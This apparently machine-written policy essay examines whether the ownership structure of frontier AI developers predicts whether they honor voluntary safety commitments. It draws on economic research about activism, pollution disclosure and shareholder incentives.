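# Does Ownership Structure Predict Whether AI Developers Honor Voluntary Safety Commitments?

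## Safety pledges, types of owner and who owns the main AI developers

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have made such pledges since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, report what they find, protect the models from theft and, in the extreme case, stop work on a model they cannot make safe.

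A company that breaks a voluntary pledge usually faces no legal penalty. It is held to its word mostly by reputational pressure, the threat of losing customers, staff, capital or official goodwill. That pressure has to reach someone who can change the decision, and who that is depends on who owns the company. Some AI developers trade on a stock exchange, some are funded by venture capital, one is part of a rocket company, and several have founders whom nobody can outvote. The type of owner may therefore predict which developers keep their pledges. Direct evidence is limited because the field has few firms, about three years of history and owners who keep changing, so much of the argument relies on evidence from older industries.

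### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments at the White House. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and to help outsiders find and report security flaws. The other four commitments, which concern public trust, are to mark AI-generated content, report what systems can and cannot do, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate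 change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, which makes 16. The promises bind them less tightly than they first appear to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A signatory could have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any testing and still kept its commitments. The September version instead compared new models with the signatory's own best model. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor them, and the text has no rule for what happens when a test goes badly.

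The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, do contain one. Sixteen companies signed initially. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), emphasized the signatories' geographic spread, which included Zhipu.ai of China (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as well as Google and OpenAI. British officials added more names on February 7, 2025, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

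Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. In this document, a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full wording. Signatories must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", explain how they will keep risk below them, and go ahead with a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below those thresholds. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause pledge is the most demanding promise in either document.

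It also leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its models have crossed them. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. Signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the change and their reasons, so a company that loosens its framework and explains why has arguably kept to the text.

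Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve by December 2025. METR is a research nonprofit that tests frontier models and came up with the idea of such policies. In most of them, the developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, the developer must add specified safeguards against theft and misuse before going further. OpenAI's version required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability.

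The frameworks differ more than one would expect from the Seoul text in what they require if safeguards fall short. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had all promised in Seoul not to "develop or deploy" a model they could not make safe, but their frameworks included a condition only for halting release. Cohere, another signatory, included neither condition.

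All twelve companies reserved the right to update their frameworks, and some have revised them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 through the latest, version 3.4. Five of the nine belong to the 3.x series, which began in February 2026. Anyone assessing whether a company kept its commitments therefore has to specify which version they mean.

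It has also become harder to say which safety commitments are voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. On its transparency page, Anthropic describes a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to satisfy that law and others, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which "remains our voluntary safety policy". Only conduct beyond what the law requires can show whether a company honors a voluntary pledge, and the law now requires more than it did in 2023.

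### What it means to honor a pledge

Saying that a company honored its pledge can mean any of three things. *Publication* means the company released the document it promised. *Implementation* means it does what the document describes. *Costly compliance* means it keeps doing so even if it loses revenue or falls behind a rival as a result.

Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a safety framework by looking at its website. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six Seoul signatories that had published none by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai in mid-2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none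 either, but they never signed in Seoul, so they had not promised to publish one.

Implementation is much harder to verify. Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each one. A company scored zero where they found no adequate document, but only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, a result equally consistent with poor security and with good security that was kept secret. The *AI Safety Index* has a related weakness, since its finding that Anthropic had "substantially implemented" its framework rests on Anthropic's own survey answer. Many commitments are also too vague for a reader to determine whether the company has kept them, according to *Evaluating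 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve of these documents.

Compliance is easier to check when a promise has a specific recipient. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. The British testers knew whether they had received access, but the public had to rely on the press. Politico had reported by late April 2024 that three of the four developers had yet to provide access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

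Costly compliance is the meaning of "honor" that matters most for a pause pledge, and it is the hardest for outsiders to observe. They can observe it only if a model crossed a threshold, holding it back would have cost real money, and somebody outside the company knew both facts. The company runs most of the tests, so it is normally the first to know that a model has crossed a threshold and may be the only one. A developer that has never built a dangerous model has a clean record by default. A visible delay doesn't prove that a developer kept its pledge either, because models are also delayed when computing power is short or they don't work well enough.

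On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) also reports the doubts of Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who gives the example of a board fight over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Such a fight would test Amodei's promise, which can't be checked by searching documents.

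A company that expects a pledge to become burdensome can rewrite it before having to act on it. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The Seoul wording probably allows a rewrite if the company publishes its reasons. But if the test is whether a company keeps its promise when doing so goes against its interests, a rewrite fails, because the promise is gone when somebody might have needed it. It therefore makes sense to count rewriting separately from keeping or breaking a pledge.

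A large company with a legal department and a habit of filing reports may publish everything it promised and still release a risky model on schedule. So even if ownership affects whether developers publish what they promised, we could infer little from that about whether it affects their decisions to pause.

### Types of owner

Types of owner differ in who chooses the directors, who profits, when owners can sell their stakes, and what the company must disclose.

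The shares of a **listed company** trade on a stock exchange. Shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share, profit from dividends and a rising share price, and can sell on any trading day. The company must publish audited accounts, describe its main risks and promptly disclose important events. A listed company with **dual-class shares** has the same disclosure duties, but some of its shares carry extra votes, which can let founders choose the directors while owning less than half of the company. Other shareholders can sell as easily as in any listed company, but they cannot overturn a decision they dislike.

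A **venture-backed company** is a young, unlisted firm whose investors expect to profit when it is sold or listed on a stock market. Founders and investors divide the board seats by contract. Until the company is sold or listed, investors can sell their shares only in private deals, often with the company's consent. The company gives investors detailed accounts and chooses what to release to the public.

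A **private equity owner** is a fund that buys control of a company, often with debt that the company must repay, and plans to sell it within several years. The fund chooses the board. Lenders and the fund's investors regularly receive financial figures, few of which are made public. None of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* has such an owner, so any claim about private equity and AI pledges has to rely on evidence from other industries.

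An **independent private company** has no venture capital or private equity fund behind it. Its owners, often a founder or a family, appoint the directors, keep the profits, never have to sell, and can disclose very little to the public. Under **state ownership**, officials or a state fund appoint the directors. The profits belong to the state, which may care more about industrial strategy or security and has no deadline for selling. How much the company discloses depends on what the state requires of its own companies. The Technology Innovation Institute, an arm of the Abu Dhabi government, is the clearest example of state ownership among the Seoul signatories.

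Companies of most of these types can also adopt a special charter, usually by becoming a **public benefit corporation**, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares at a discount because of it. The charter changes what directors must consider, but does not by itself change who profits or when they can sell their shares. A company can also give up this status, as xAI did in May 2024, about a year after adopting it.

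### Who owns the nine developers

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 is the most recent broad comparison of developers' conduct and covers evidence collected through June 3, 2026. It describes Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each as a "for-profit company", a label too broad for comparing types of owner. The table sorts all nine developers by type of owner, on that date and six months later.

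| Developer | Owner type on June 3, 2026 | Owner type in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture-backed; public benefit corporation | Listed (Nasdaq, since November 19); founders hold 50.1% of votes; public benefit corporation |
| OpenAI | Venture-backed; public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Unchanged; listing postponed |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet: listed, founder control | Unchanged |
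| Meta | Listed, founder control | Unchanged |
| Z.ai | Listed (Hong Kong, since January 8) | Unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba Group: listed (New York and Hong Kong) | Unchanged |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX: unlisted, founder control | Part of SpaceX: listed since June, founder control |
| DeepSeek | Unlisted, founder control | Unlisted, founder control |
| Mistral | Venture-backed | Unchanged |

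Anthropic was still unlisted on the June date, although it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents two days earlier, on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and began trading on November 19. OpenAI also filed preliminary papers in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had delayed its plans. xAI was no longer a separate company by June. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, confirmed on February 2 that it had bought xAI in an all-stock deal valuing xAI at roughly $250 billion. SpaceX went public later in June.

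DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, so it is closer to an independent private company than any of the other developers. Its December entry is the least certain in the table because unlisted firms do not have to announce new investors publicly.

Four of the nine developers were publicly listed, directly or through a parent, at the index's cutoff, and six are now. The July grades for Anthropic and xAI reflect their conduct under earlier owners, so they are not evidence about listed companies.

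Most of the developers also fit more than one type, and Anthropic fits several. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. A single share of another class gives the founders their voting majority. That share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Amodei and six other people, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders still cannot fill the whole board, because a trust with no financial stake in the company appoints four of the seven directors.

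The founders of Alphabet and Meta keep control more simply, through shares with extra votes. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the directors, no matter how many shares outsiders hold. At these companies, being listed affects how easily investors can sell their shares and how much they learn about the business, but has little effect on who makes the decisions.

This makes it hard to isolate the effect of a stock-market listing. A fair test would compare founder-controlled developers with listed frontier developers controlled by ordinary shareholders. Microsoft and Amazon come closest to the latter, with one vote per share and no majority holder. Both signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but the *AI Safety Index* grades neither.

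## How outside pressure reaches the people who decide

A simple rule describes when reputational pressure is strong enough to make a company keep a costly pledge. The company keeps it if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of keeping the pledge, p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and L is what the company would then expect to lose in customers, staff, capital and official goodwill. The rule leaves out conscience. Some people keep promises that cost them money, and a founder whom nobody can outvote is freer to do so than a chief executive whom shareholders can replace.

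### How the owner could change each term

The cost of a delay depends on how long the owner can wait for revenue. Alphabet could hold back a model for two months and rely on its advertising income. A venture-backed company that has to raise money in those two months might lose the funding round, and a company with debt from a private equity buyout still has to pay the interest. If the company is listed, investors may sell their shares because of the delay itself.

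A stock market listing should make outsiders more likely to notice when a company breaks a safety commitment, because analysts read listed companies' filings. But disclosure rules cover what matters to investors, which may not include the results of internal tests for dangerous abilities. Employees and outside testers can reveal a breach no matter who owns the company.

Of the four possible losses, the loss of customers probably depends least on who owns the developer. Customers can leave any developer, although fewer may do so if they would also have to give up a large parent company's other products. Staff can leave too, but those paid in unlisted shares may have to wait years to sell them, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the company. The risk of losing capital varies most with ownership. Shareholders in a listed company can sell the same day, venture investors can refuse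 to join the next funding round, and an independent private company has no outside investors to lose. Official goodwill includes government contracts, permits and lenient treatment by regulators. Under state ownership, the officials whose goodwill is at stake also own the company, and they may want the model released.

The table applies the rule to one pledge under two owners. A developer has promised to finish two months of extra safety tests before releasing a model. All the figures are invented for illustration.

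| | Listed company with many small shareholders | Independent private company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the pledge | $200 million | $200 million |
| Chance that outsiders notice a breach | 50% | 30% |
| Loss of customers | $150 million | $150 million |
| Loss of staff | $50 million | $50 million |
| Loss of capital | $250 million | None |
| Loss of official goodwill | $100 million | $100 million |
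| Expected loss from a breach | $275 million | $90 million |
| Decision | Keeps the pledge | Breaks the pledge |

Most of the gap comes from capital. If outsiders were as likely to notice a breach at the private company as at the listed one, the private company would still expect to lose only $150 million. It would keep the pledge only if the chance of being caught rose above two in three.

The listed company would also break the pledge, however, if investors disliked the delay enough to add $100 million to its cost, or if the model were valuable enough to double the cost of waiting. A pause pledge is most likely to matter for a very valuable model, so pressure strong enough to make a company publish a safety framework may be much too weak to make it pause.

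Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers. Researchers have measured some of them in other industries, mostly by studying activists, polluters and share prices.

### Activists and investors

Economists use the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct by pressuring it directly instead of lobbying for a law. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, Baron (2001) modeled an activist whose influence comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. He distinguished three reasons a company might behave responsibly: doing so is profitable, its managers are altruistic, or an activist has threatened the company. These reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside until circumstances change. For example, a company that acted only under threat has no reason to continue once the activist loses interest.

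Activists can also put pressure on a company by buying its shares. Anyone who holds enough shares in a listed US company can submit a proposal for a vote at its annual meeting, and the company needs the securities regulator's permission to leave it out. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) reports that the animal rights group PETA held shares in more than 80 companies by 2010. Activists cannot use this method at a company whose shares the public cannot buy.

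McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists targeted more often were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or publish a report on the subject. Those that took these steps became more receptive to later shareholder proposals. Nike, their main example, resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, then adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 after protests at more than 40 universities. In 2001 it added a report and a committee.

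The researchers argue that companies adopt these devices to defend themselves and, in doing so, give critics better information and an ally on the board. That would be encouraging for AI, where outsiders can cite a published safety framework when they criticize the developer. But the researchers measured receptivity by how companies handled proposals, and a company can let shareholders vote on a proposal, or even agree to it, without giving up much money.

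The effect on capital is easier to measure. Two of the same three researchers earlier examined 342 protests against listed US companies between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 trading days around a protest, the target's shares returned about 1 percent less than the market's movements would predict. When the researchers removed cases that coincided with other major company news, the average shortfall was 0.4 percent, which would be $400 million for a company worth $100 billion. The researchers measured only investors' initial reaction, however, and some of the loss may have been temporary.

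Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the protest concerned labor and about 5.5 points lower when it concerned consumers, while protests about the environment had no statistically detectable effect. Returns fell further when a protest got more press coverage, but not when it drew more protesters. Investors seem to have reacted mainly when a protest suggested trouble with people the company needed.

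Research on pollution supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, leaving little loss to attribute to a damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result with the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent cases.

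Investors may do little to enforce pledges about frontier AI. A breach that exposes the public to a dangerous model resembles pollution more than a faulty product, because most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. If investors treat it like pollution and there is no fine, the developer could lose almost no capital. Some breaches would do the developer more financial harm. Weak protection of model weights, for instance, might also make business customers worry about their own data.

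In the protest data, activists tended to target large companies with weak finances and companies that others had already targeted. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, examined 552 environmental campaigns against 273 US firms between 1988 and 2003 and found that smaller, less visible firms faced fewer campaigns. A little-known AI developer may face less pressure than a famous one with the same conduct. That difference has as much to do with size and fame as with ownership, and the effects of size and ownership are easy to confuse because listed companies tend to be large.

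Baron pointed out that a campaign affects the competitive position of the target's rivals as well as the target's own costs. Activists who slow the most visible developer may therefore help one that nobody is watching. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, concluded from a model of corporate campaigns that they do the most good against a company that cares intensely about its reputation and causes a serious harm. Frontier AI plausibly meets the condition about harm, but whether a developer cares enough about its reputation may depend on its owner.

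### Lighter scrutiny as a reward

The goodwill of officials may matter more to a company than public approval. The best evidence comes from the 33/50 program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Joining was voluntary, and nobody could enforce the targets. By 1995 the EPA had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had joined.

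Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, asked why companies joined a voluntary program to reduce pollution. Public recognition was an unlikely reason, since even a researcher needed some effort to find out who had joined. Innes and Sam suspected that companies hoped for fewer inspections, although the agency had said the program was "enforcement neutral" and members would get no relief.

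The study compared 165 manufacturers that joined with 160 that did not. After adjusting for size, emissions, industry and other differences, it estimated that a company was about 12 percentage points more likely to join if regulators had taken enforcement action against it in the previous two years. More inspections also made joining more likely. The study then followed 1,257 plants through 1995. After adjusting for differences in the plants' emissions, it estimated that membership had by then reduced a plant's inspections by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the statistical method, and its chance of facing an enforcement action by 44 percent.

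The companies with the most to gain from lighter scrutiny were the most likely to join, and those that joined received it. Innes and Sam infer that the companies expected this reward. They did not observe those expectations, though, and joining may instead have improved plants' management in ways that gave inspectors less reason to visit. But the size of the drop in inspections makes it hard to believe that membership made no practical difference.

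Companies joined more often in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which is consistent with wanting to head off stricter laws. Companies in industries facing boycotts may also have joined more readily, but selling directly to consumers made no clear difference.

The program seems to have reduced pollution too. Innes and Sam estimate that membership cut members' emissions by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. Other researchers had estimated a cut of less than 19 percent, or none after accounting for the general decline in emissions over time. In Innes and Sam's sample, companies that stayed out had made larger percentage cuts before the program began than companies that joined, contrary to critics' suspicion that companies joined because they had nearly met the targets already.

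Two differences limit what this implies for AI. The EPA had inspectors and could start legal proceedings, so it could offer companies lighter enforcement as a reward. The US government had no comparable system for frontier AI when companies made their White House commitments in July 2023. Official goodwill may matter more to developers now that California can enforce a law on safety frameworks. The EPA could also measure the result it wanted, because companies had to report their toxic releases every year. Without equivalent reporting for AI, officials might reward a developer for signing a pledge and never learn whether the developer kept it.

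The 33/50 results also cannot show whether ownership matters, because Innes and Sam did not compare types of owner and took their financial data from Compustat, which covers mostly listed companies. In principle, an inspector can visit a plant regardless of who owns it, so the desire for regulators' goodwill could be the only form of pressure that reaches listed and unlisted companies about equally.

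### Small shareholders and large ones

Shareholders may sell when they expect to lose money, but as members of the public they may also want a company to spend money to avoid harming them. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models how this affects a company's decisions.

Suppose a safeguard costs the company C and brings a total benefit B, spread equally over the N people in society. Each person gains B/N. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company also pays sC, through lower profits. That shareholder favors the safeguard if

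B/N > sC

A social planner, who counts everyone's gains and losses equally, would approve the safeguard whenever B is greater than C. A shareholder who owns exactly 1/N of the company agrees with the planner, because that shareholder gets 1/N of the benefit and bears 1/N of the cost. Larger shareholders reject some safeguards that would benefit society. Very small ones support some that cost more than they are worth, because other people bear almost all of the cost.

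Votes in the model are proportional to shares, and the weighted median shareholder decides what the company does. This is the shareholder whose stake brings the total past half when stakes are added from smallest to largest. In the paper's example, six owners hold 7, 10, 15, 15, 20 and 33 percent. The first four stakes add up to 47 percent, so the owner with 20 percent is decisive.

Spreading ownership more evenly usually makes the company more careful, but not always. If the largest owner in the example gives 6 percentage points to the smallest, the decisive stake falls from 20 to 15 percent and the company accepts more safeguards. If the 6 points go to the owner with 20 percent, that owner remains decisive with 26 percent and wants fewer safeguards. In this model, transferring shares to someone who had none never makes the company less careful. By that logic, selling shares to the public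 should help if the voting rights are sold with them.

Where dual-class shares let founders decide the vote, as at Alphabet and Meta, only the founders' share of the profits matters, however many small investors hold the rest. Anthropic fits this pattern less neatly because a trust with no financial stake in the company appoints most of its directors.

The result is much weaker when the harm is global. Suppose a safeguard costs a $1.75 trillion company $1 billion and brings benefits worth $10 billion, shared equally by 8 billion people, so that each person gains $1.25. A shareholder with $1,000 of stock bears about 57 cents of the cost and favors the safeguard. One with $100,000 bears about $57 and opposes it, although the benefit to the world is ten times the cost. Anyone with more than roughly $2,200 of stock loses more than they gain, and a founder who owns 1 percent of the company loses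 about $10 million.

Kwok and colleagues expect their own predictions to apply less to carbon dioxide than to particulate matter, which does most of its damage nearby. A few thousand shareholders may be a noticeable part of the population affected by a local pollutant. When the pollutant is global, almost none of the people affected are owners, even if the company goes from 1,000 owners to 10,000. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would resemble carbon dioxide in this respect.

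AI might differ in how much each person stands to lose. If a $1 billion safeguard reduced everyone's risk of death, and each of the world's 8 billion people would pay $1,000 for that reduction, the benefit would be 8,000 times the cost. Anyone with less than $1.75 million of shares would favor the safeguard, because their part of the cost would be less than $1,000. A founder who owned 1 percent of the company would bear $10 million of the cost, and would have to value the reduction in risk at more than that to favor it. Whether shareholders want a safeguard depends heavily on how dangerous they think the technology is, and they disagree widely about that.

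The working paper contains no empirical tests. It describes the cleanest test as a comparison of how large and small shareholders of the same company vote on environmental projects, because comparisons between companies or countries mix ownership with too many other differences. A related study, *Impacts of ownership changes on emissions and industrial production* (Chlond and Germeshausen, 2025), found that European plants that stayed open after a change of owner did not change their emissions. The study did not sort owners by the size of their stakes, so it does not test the model directly.

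Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. It assumes that shareholders vote, but van Benthem told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that only about 30 percent of small private investors do. Those who don't vote are the people who, according to the model, would favor safeguards. He suggested making voting easier and pressing pension funds, which hold large stakes for many small savers, but he considers regulation much more effective than either. Shareholders also rarely vote on anything as specific as whether to release an AI model, which managers and directors normally decide.

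Shareholders must also know what the safeguard would achieve, because they cannot vote to reduce a risk they have never heard of. Neighbors can smell a factory's smoke, and regulators publish figures on toxic releases, but the danger from an unreleased AI model is known mainly to its developer, which may have good reasons to keep the details secret.

Finally, the owners must expect to suffer the harm themselves. In the model, an owner who lives far from a polluting factory gains nothing from cleaning it up and opposes spending any money on it. Global AI risks expose more owners to harm, but a shareholder may still expect the damage to fall mainly on other people or to arrive after selling the shares.

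Owners can also lose money through their other investments when a company causes harm. Ye used US data on toxic releases from 1987 to 2019 and found that plants released less when their institutional owners also held large stakes in nearby firms. Ye compared plants of the same parent company, and mergers between financial institutions provided evidence that the ownership caused the difference. Mutual funds with more money invested near a plant were also more likely to support environmental proposals at its parent. The model of Kwok and colleagues predicts that large investors like these will resist safeguards, but these investors seem to have favored safeguards because pollution hurt their other investments. The managers of a fund that owns part of nearly every large company would have a similar reason to worry about an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy, if they believed one was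 likely enough to affect the fund's returns.

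## Stock-market listing: more scrutiny, but not always better conduct

A stock-market listing could improve a company's conduct, because more people watch listed companies than private ones. But it could also make conduct worse, because shareholders compare profits every quarter, and managers who worry about that comparison may skimp on anything that pays off late or mainly benefits outsiders. Economists have tested these two possible effects mostly on pollution, because regulators collect pollution figures from both listed and private companies.

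### Greenhouse gas emissions

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, matched the financial records of 2,345 US companies to plants that the EPA regulated between 2007 and 2016. They recorded whether each company was listed, backed by a private equity fund or independent in each year. They chose greenhouse gases because a company that emits them suffers very little of the harm. Earlier research had also found that cutting these gases costs power companies money, so low emissions in that industry are probably not just a side effect of saving money. A pause pledge is similar because the developer bears the burden of the delay, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

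After adjusting for industry, state, revenue, assets, debt and other differences, Shive and Forster estimated that independent private companies emitted 33 percent less than listed ones. The gap was 72 percent in a second dataset, which covers the largest emitters and relies mostly on hourly readings from instruments at the plants. Companies backed by private equity funds rarely differed from listed companies. The results held when the researchers paired each private company with the listed company in its industry that was closest in size.

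The adjustments matter a great deal. In the raw figures, independent companies emitted less in total but more per dollar of revenue, and they were more common in industries with heavy emissions. Electric utilities allow a better comparison because their output is known in megawatt-hours. Among utilities, the gap was only about a fifth, and it halved when Shive and Forster accounted for the age of the generators, which averaged 24 years at independent utilities and 27 at listed ones. Independent utilities might have newer generators because careful owners replace old ones sooner, or simply because the companies were founded later, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

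Independent companies also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions and smaller penalties, though these results were less robust. When the researchers compared matched pairs of companies, only the difference in court cases remained statistically significant.

The "independent private" group is an odd comparison for AI developers. Among private energy companies, the most common form was the cooperative, which its customers own. Another company in the sample belonged mostly to farmers. Such owners have no share price to protect, and their dealings with the company go beyond collecting its profits. The members of a rural electricity cooperative have little in common with DeepSeek's founder, who is competing to build frontier AI. The sample also favored larger private companies and those that published accounts because they had sold bonds to the public, so it largely leaves out the most secretive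 owners.

Among listed companies, those with 10 percentage points more mutual fund ownership emitted about 10 percent less, which is roughly a third of the gap between listed and independent companies. Funds may have pressed managers to pollute less, or they may have preferred to buy cleaner companies. Depending on which other variables the researchers included, either actively managed funds or index funds accounted for the link. The result is consistent with Ye's finding, from data on toxic releases, that plants polluted less when their institutional owners had large stakes in firms nearby.

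### Toxic releases after a disclosure rule

The greenhouse gas data compare levels of pollution but do not show how different owners respond when outsiders suddenly learn more about their pollution. A 1995 change in US reporting rules came closer to testing that. The EPA added 243 chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which factories must report their toxic waste and emissions every year. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) followed 38,086 plants through 2000 to see which kinds of owner reduced their releases of the newly added chemicals.

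The researchers set out two opposite predictions. Listed companies' plants might improve faster, because activists target these companies and bad news can lower their share price. Or they might improve more slowly, because new equipment takes years to pay for itself, if it ever does, and shareholders want profits sooner.

The results fit the second prediction better. After adjusting for production and employment, reported releases rose by about 13 percent a year at listed companies' plants and about 7 percent at private companies' plants. The difference remained when the researchers counted only emissions to the air and weighted each chemical by how toxic it is to breathe. The claim that private companies "improved more" after disclosure therefore means that their releases grew more slowly.

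*Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), an essay in The Regulatory Review by Toffel and Dowell, two of the researchers, connects the result to listed companies' focus on short-term returns. The working paper, however, also offered a second explanation, that private companies often have a few dominant owners who care about their standing in the community. The researchers could not yet separate the two with their data. The journal version, *How firms respond to mandatory information disclosure* (2013), revised the working paper's findings on large and small plants but kept the result on ownership.

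Factories did not report these chemicals to the register before 1995, so nobody can check whether the two groups' releases were already following different trends. Shive and Forster decided not to use the register, partly because factories may choose their own calculation methods and the EPA warns that accuracy varies widely. Listed companies may also have become more thorough at counting their releases over those years, which would make their plants look worse even if they polluted no more. This is a familiar problem in comparing safety records. For example, a developer that looks harder for dangerous abilities in its models will report more of them.

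### Cleaner air for visiting investors

Investors do affect factories' conduct while they are visiting. Companies on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange must disclose investors' site visits within two trading days, which creates an unusual record of when outsiders were present. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wei, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined records of 30,948 visits to 2,366 manufacturing sites from 2012 to 2019 with daily estimates of fine-particle pollution based partly on satellite data. To separate a factory's own pollution from citywide smog, they took the average level within one kilometer of the site and subtracted the average one to three kilometers away.

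On the day of a visit, this local excess was about 16 percent below its usual level. It started to fall two days before the investors came and was back to normal two days after. The excess averaged only 0.09 micrograms per cubic meter, in places where total pollution was about 50, so a neighbor would not have noticed the difference. The finding is persuasive because of its timing and location. Pollution did not fall when investors met managers online, and it did not fall at the same company's other plants.

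The factories gave off as much heat as usual during visits, so they had probably not cut production. The drop occurred mostly at companies with plenty of pollution-control equipment. Wei and colleagues infer that managers ran filters and scrubbers harder for the visit and ran them less at other times to save money.

Almost all of the effect came from visits by people who already owned shares. Investors who had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment, a public promise to consider environmental and social issues, had no additional effect. The drop was also larger at companies with high valuations and good governance ratings, where less trickery might be expected. The researchers argue that strict oversight makes managers more afraid of disappointing shareholders, and that hiding the smoke for a few days is a cheap way to avoid doing so.

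The study covered only listed companies, so it can't compare them with privately owned ones, but it does show a weakness in the idea that shareholder scrutiny keeps a company to its word. Under the previous section's rule, the chance that outsiders would notice a breach was high for a few days and low for the rest of the year, and the companies adjusted their conduct accordingly. An AI developer that schedules an external test of its model in advance has the same opportunity.

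### Who sets targets and publishes plans

Listed companies make public promises more often than private ones. A net zero target is a promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions and offset or remove whatever is left. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Privately-owned firms unprepared for incoming climate regulation* (2024), 70 of the world's 100 largest listed companies had such a target, compared with 40 of the 100 largest private ones. Portfolio Adviser's *Less than a third of private companies set net-zero targets* reported that Net Zero Tracker had counted 69 and 32 two years earlier, so private companies had begun to catch up.

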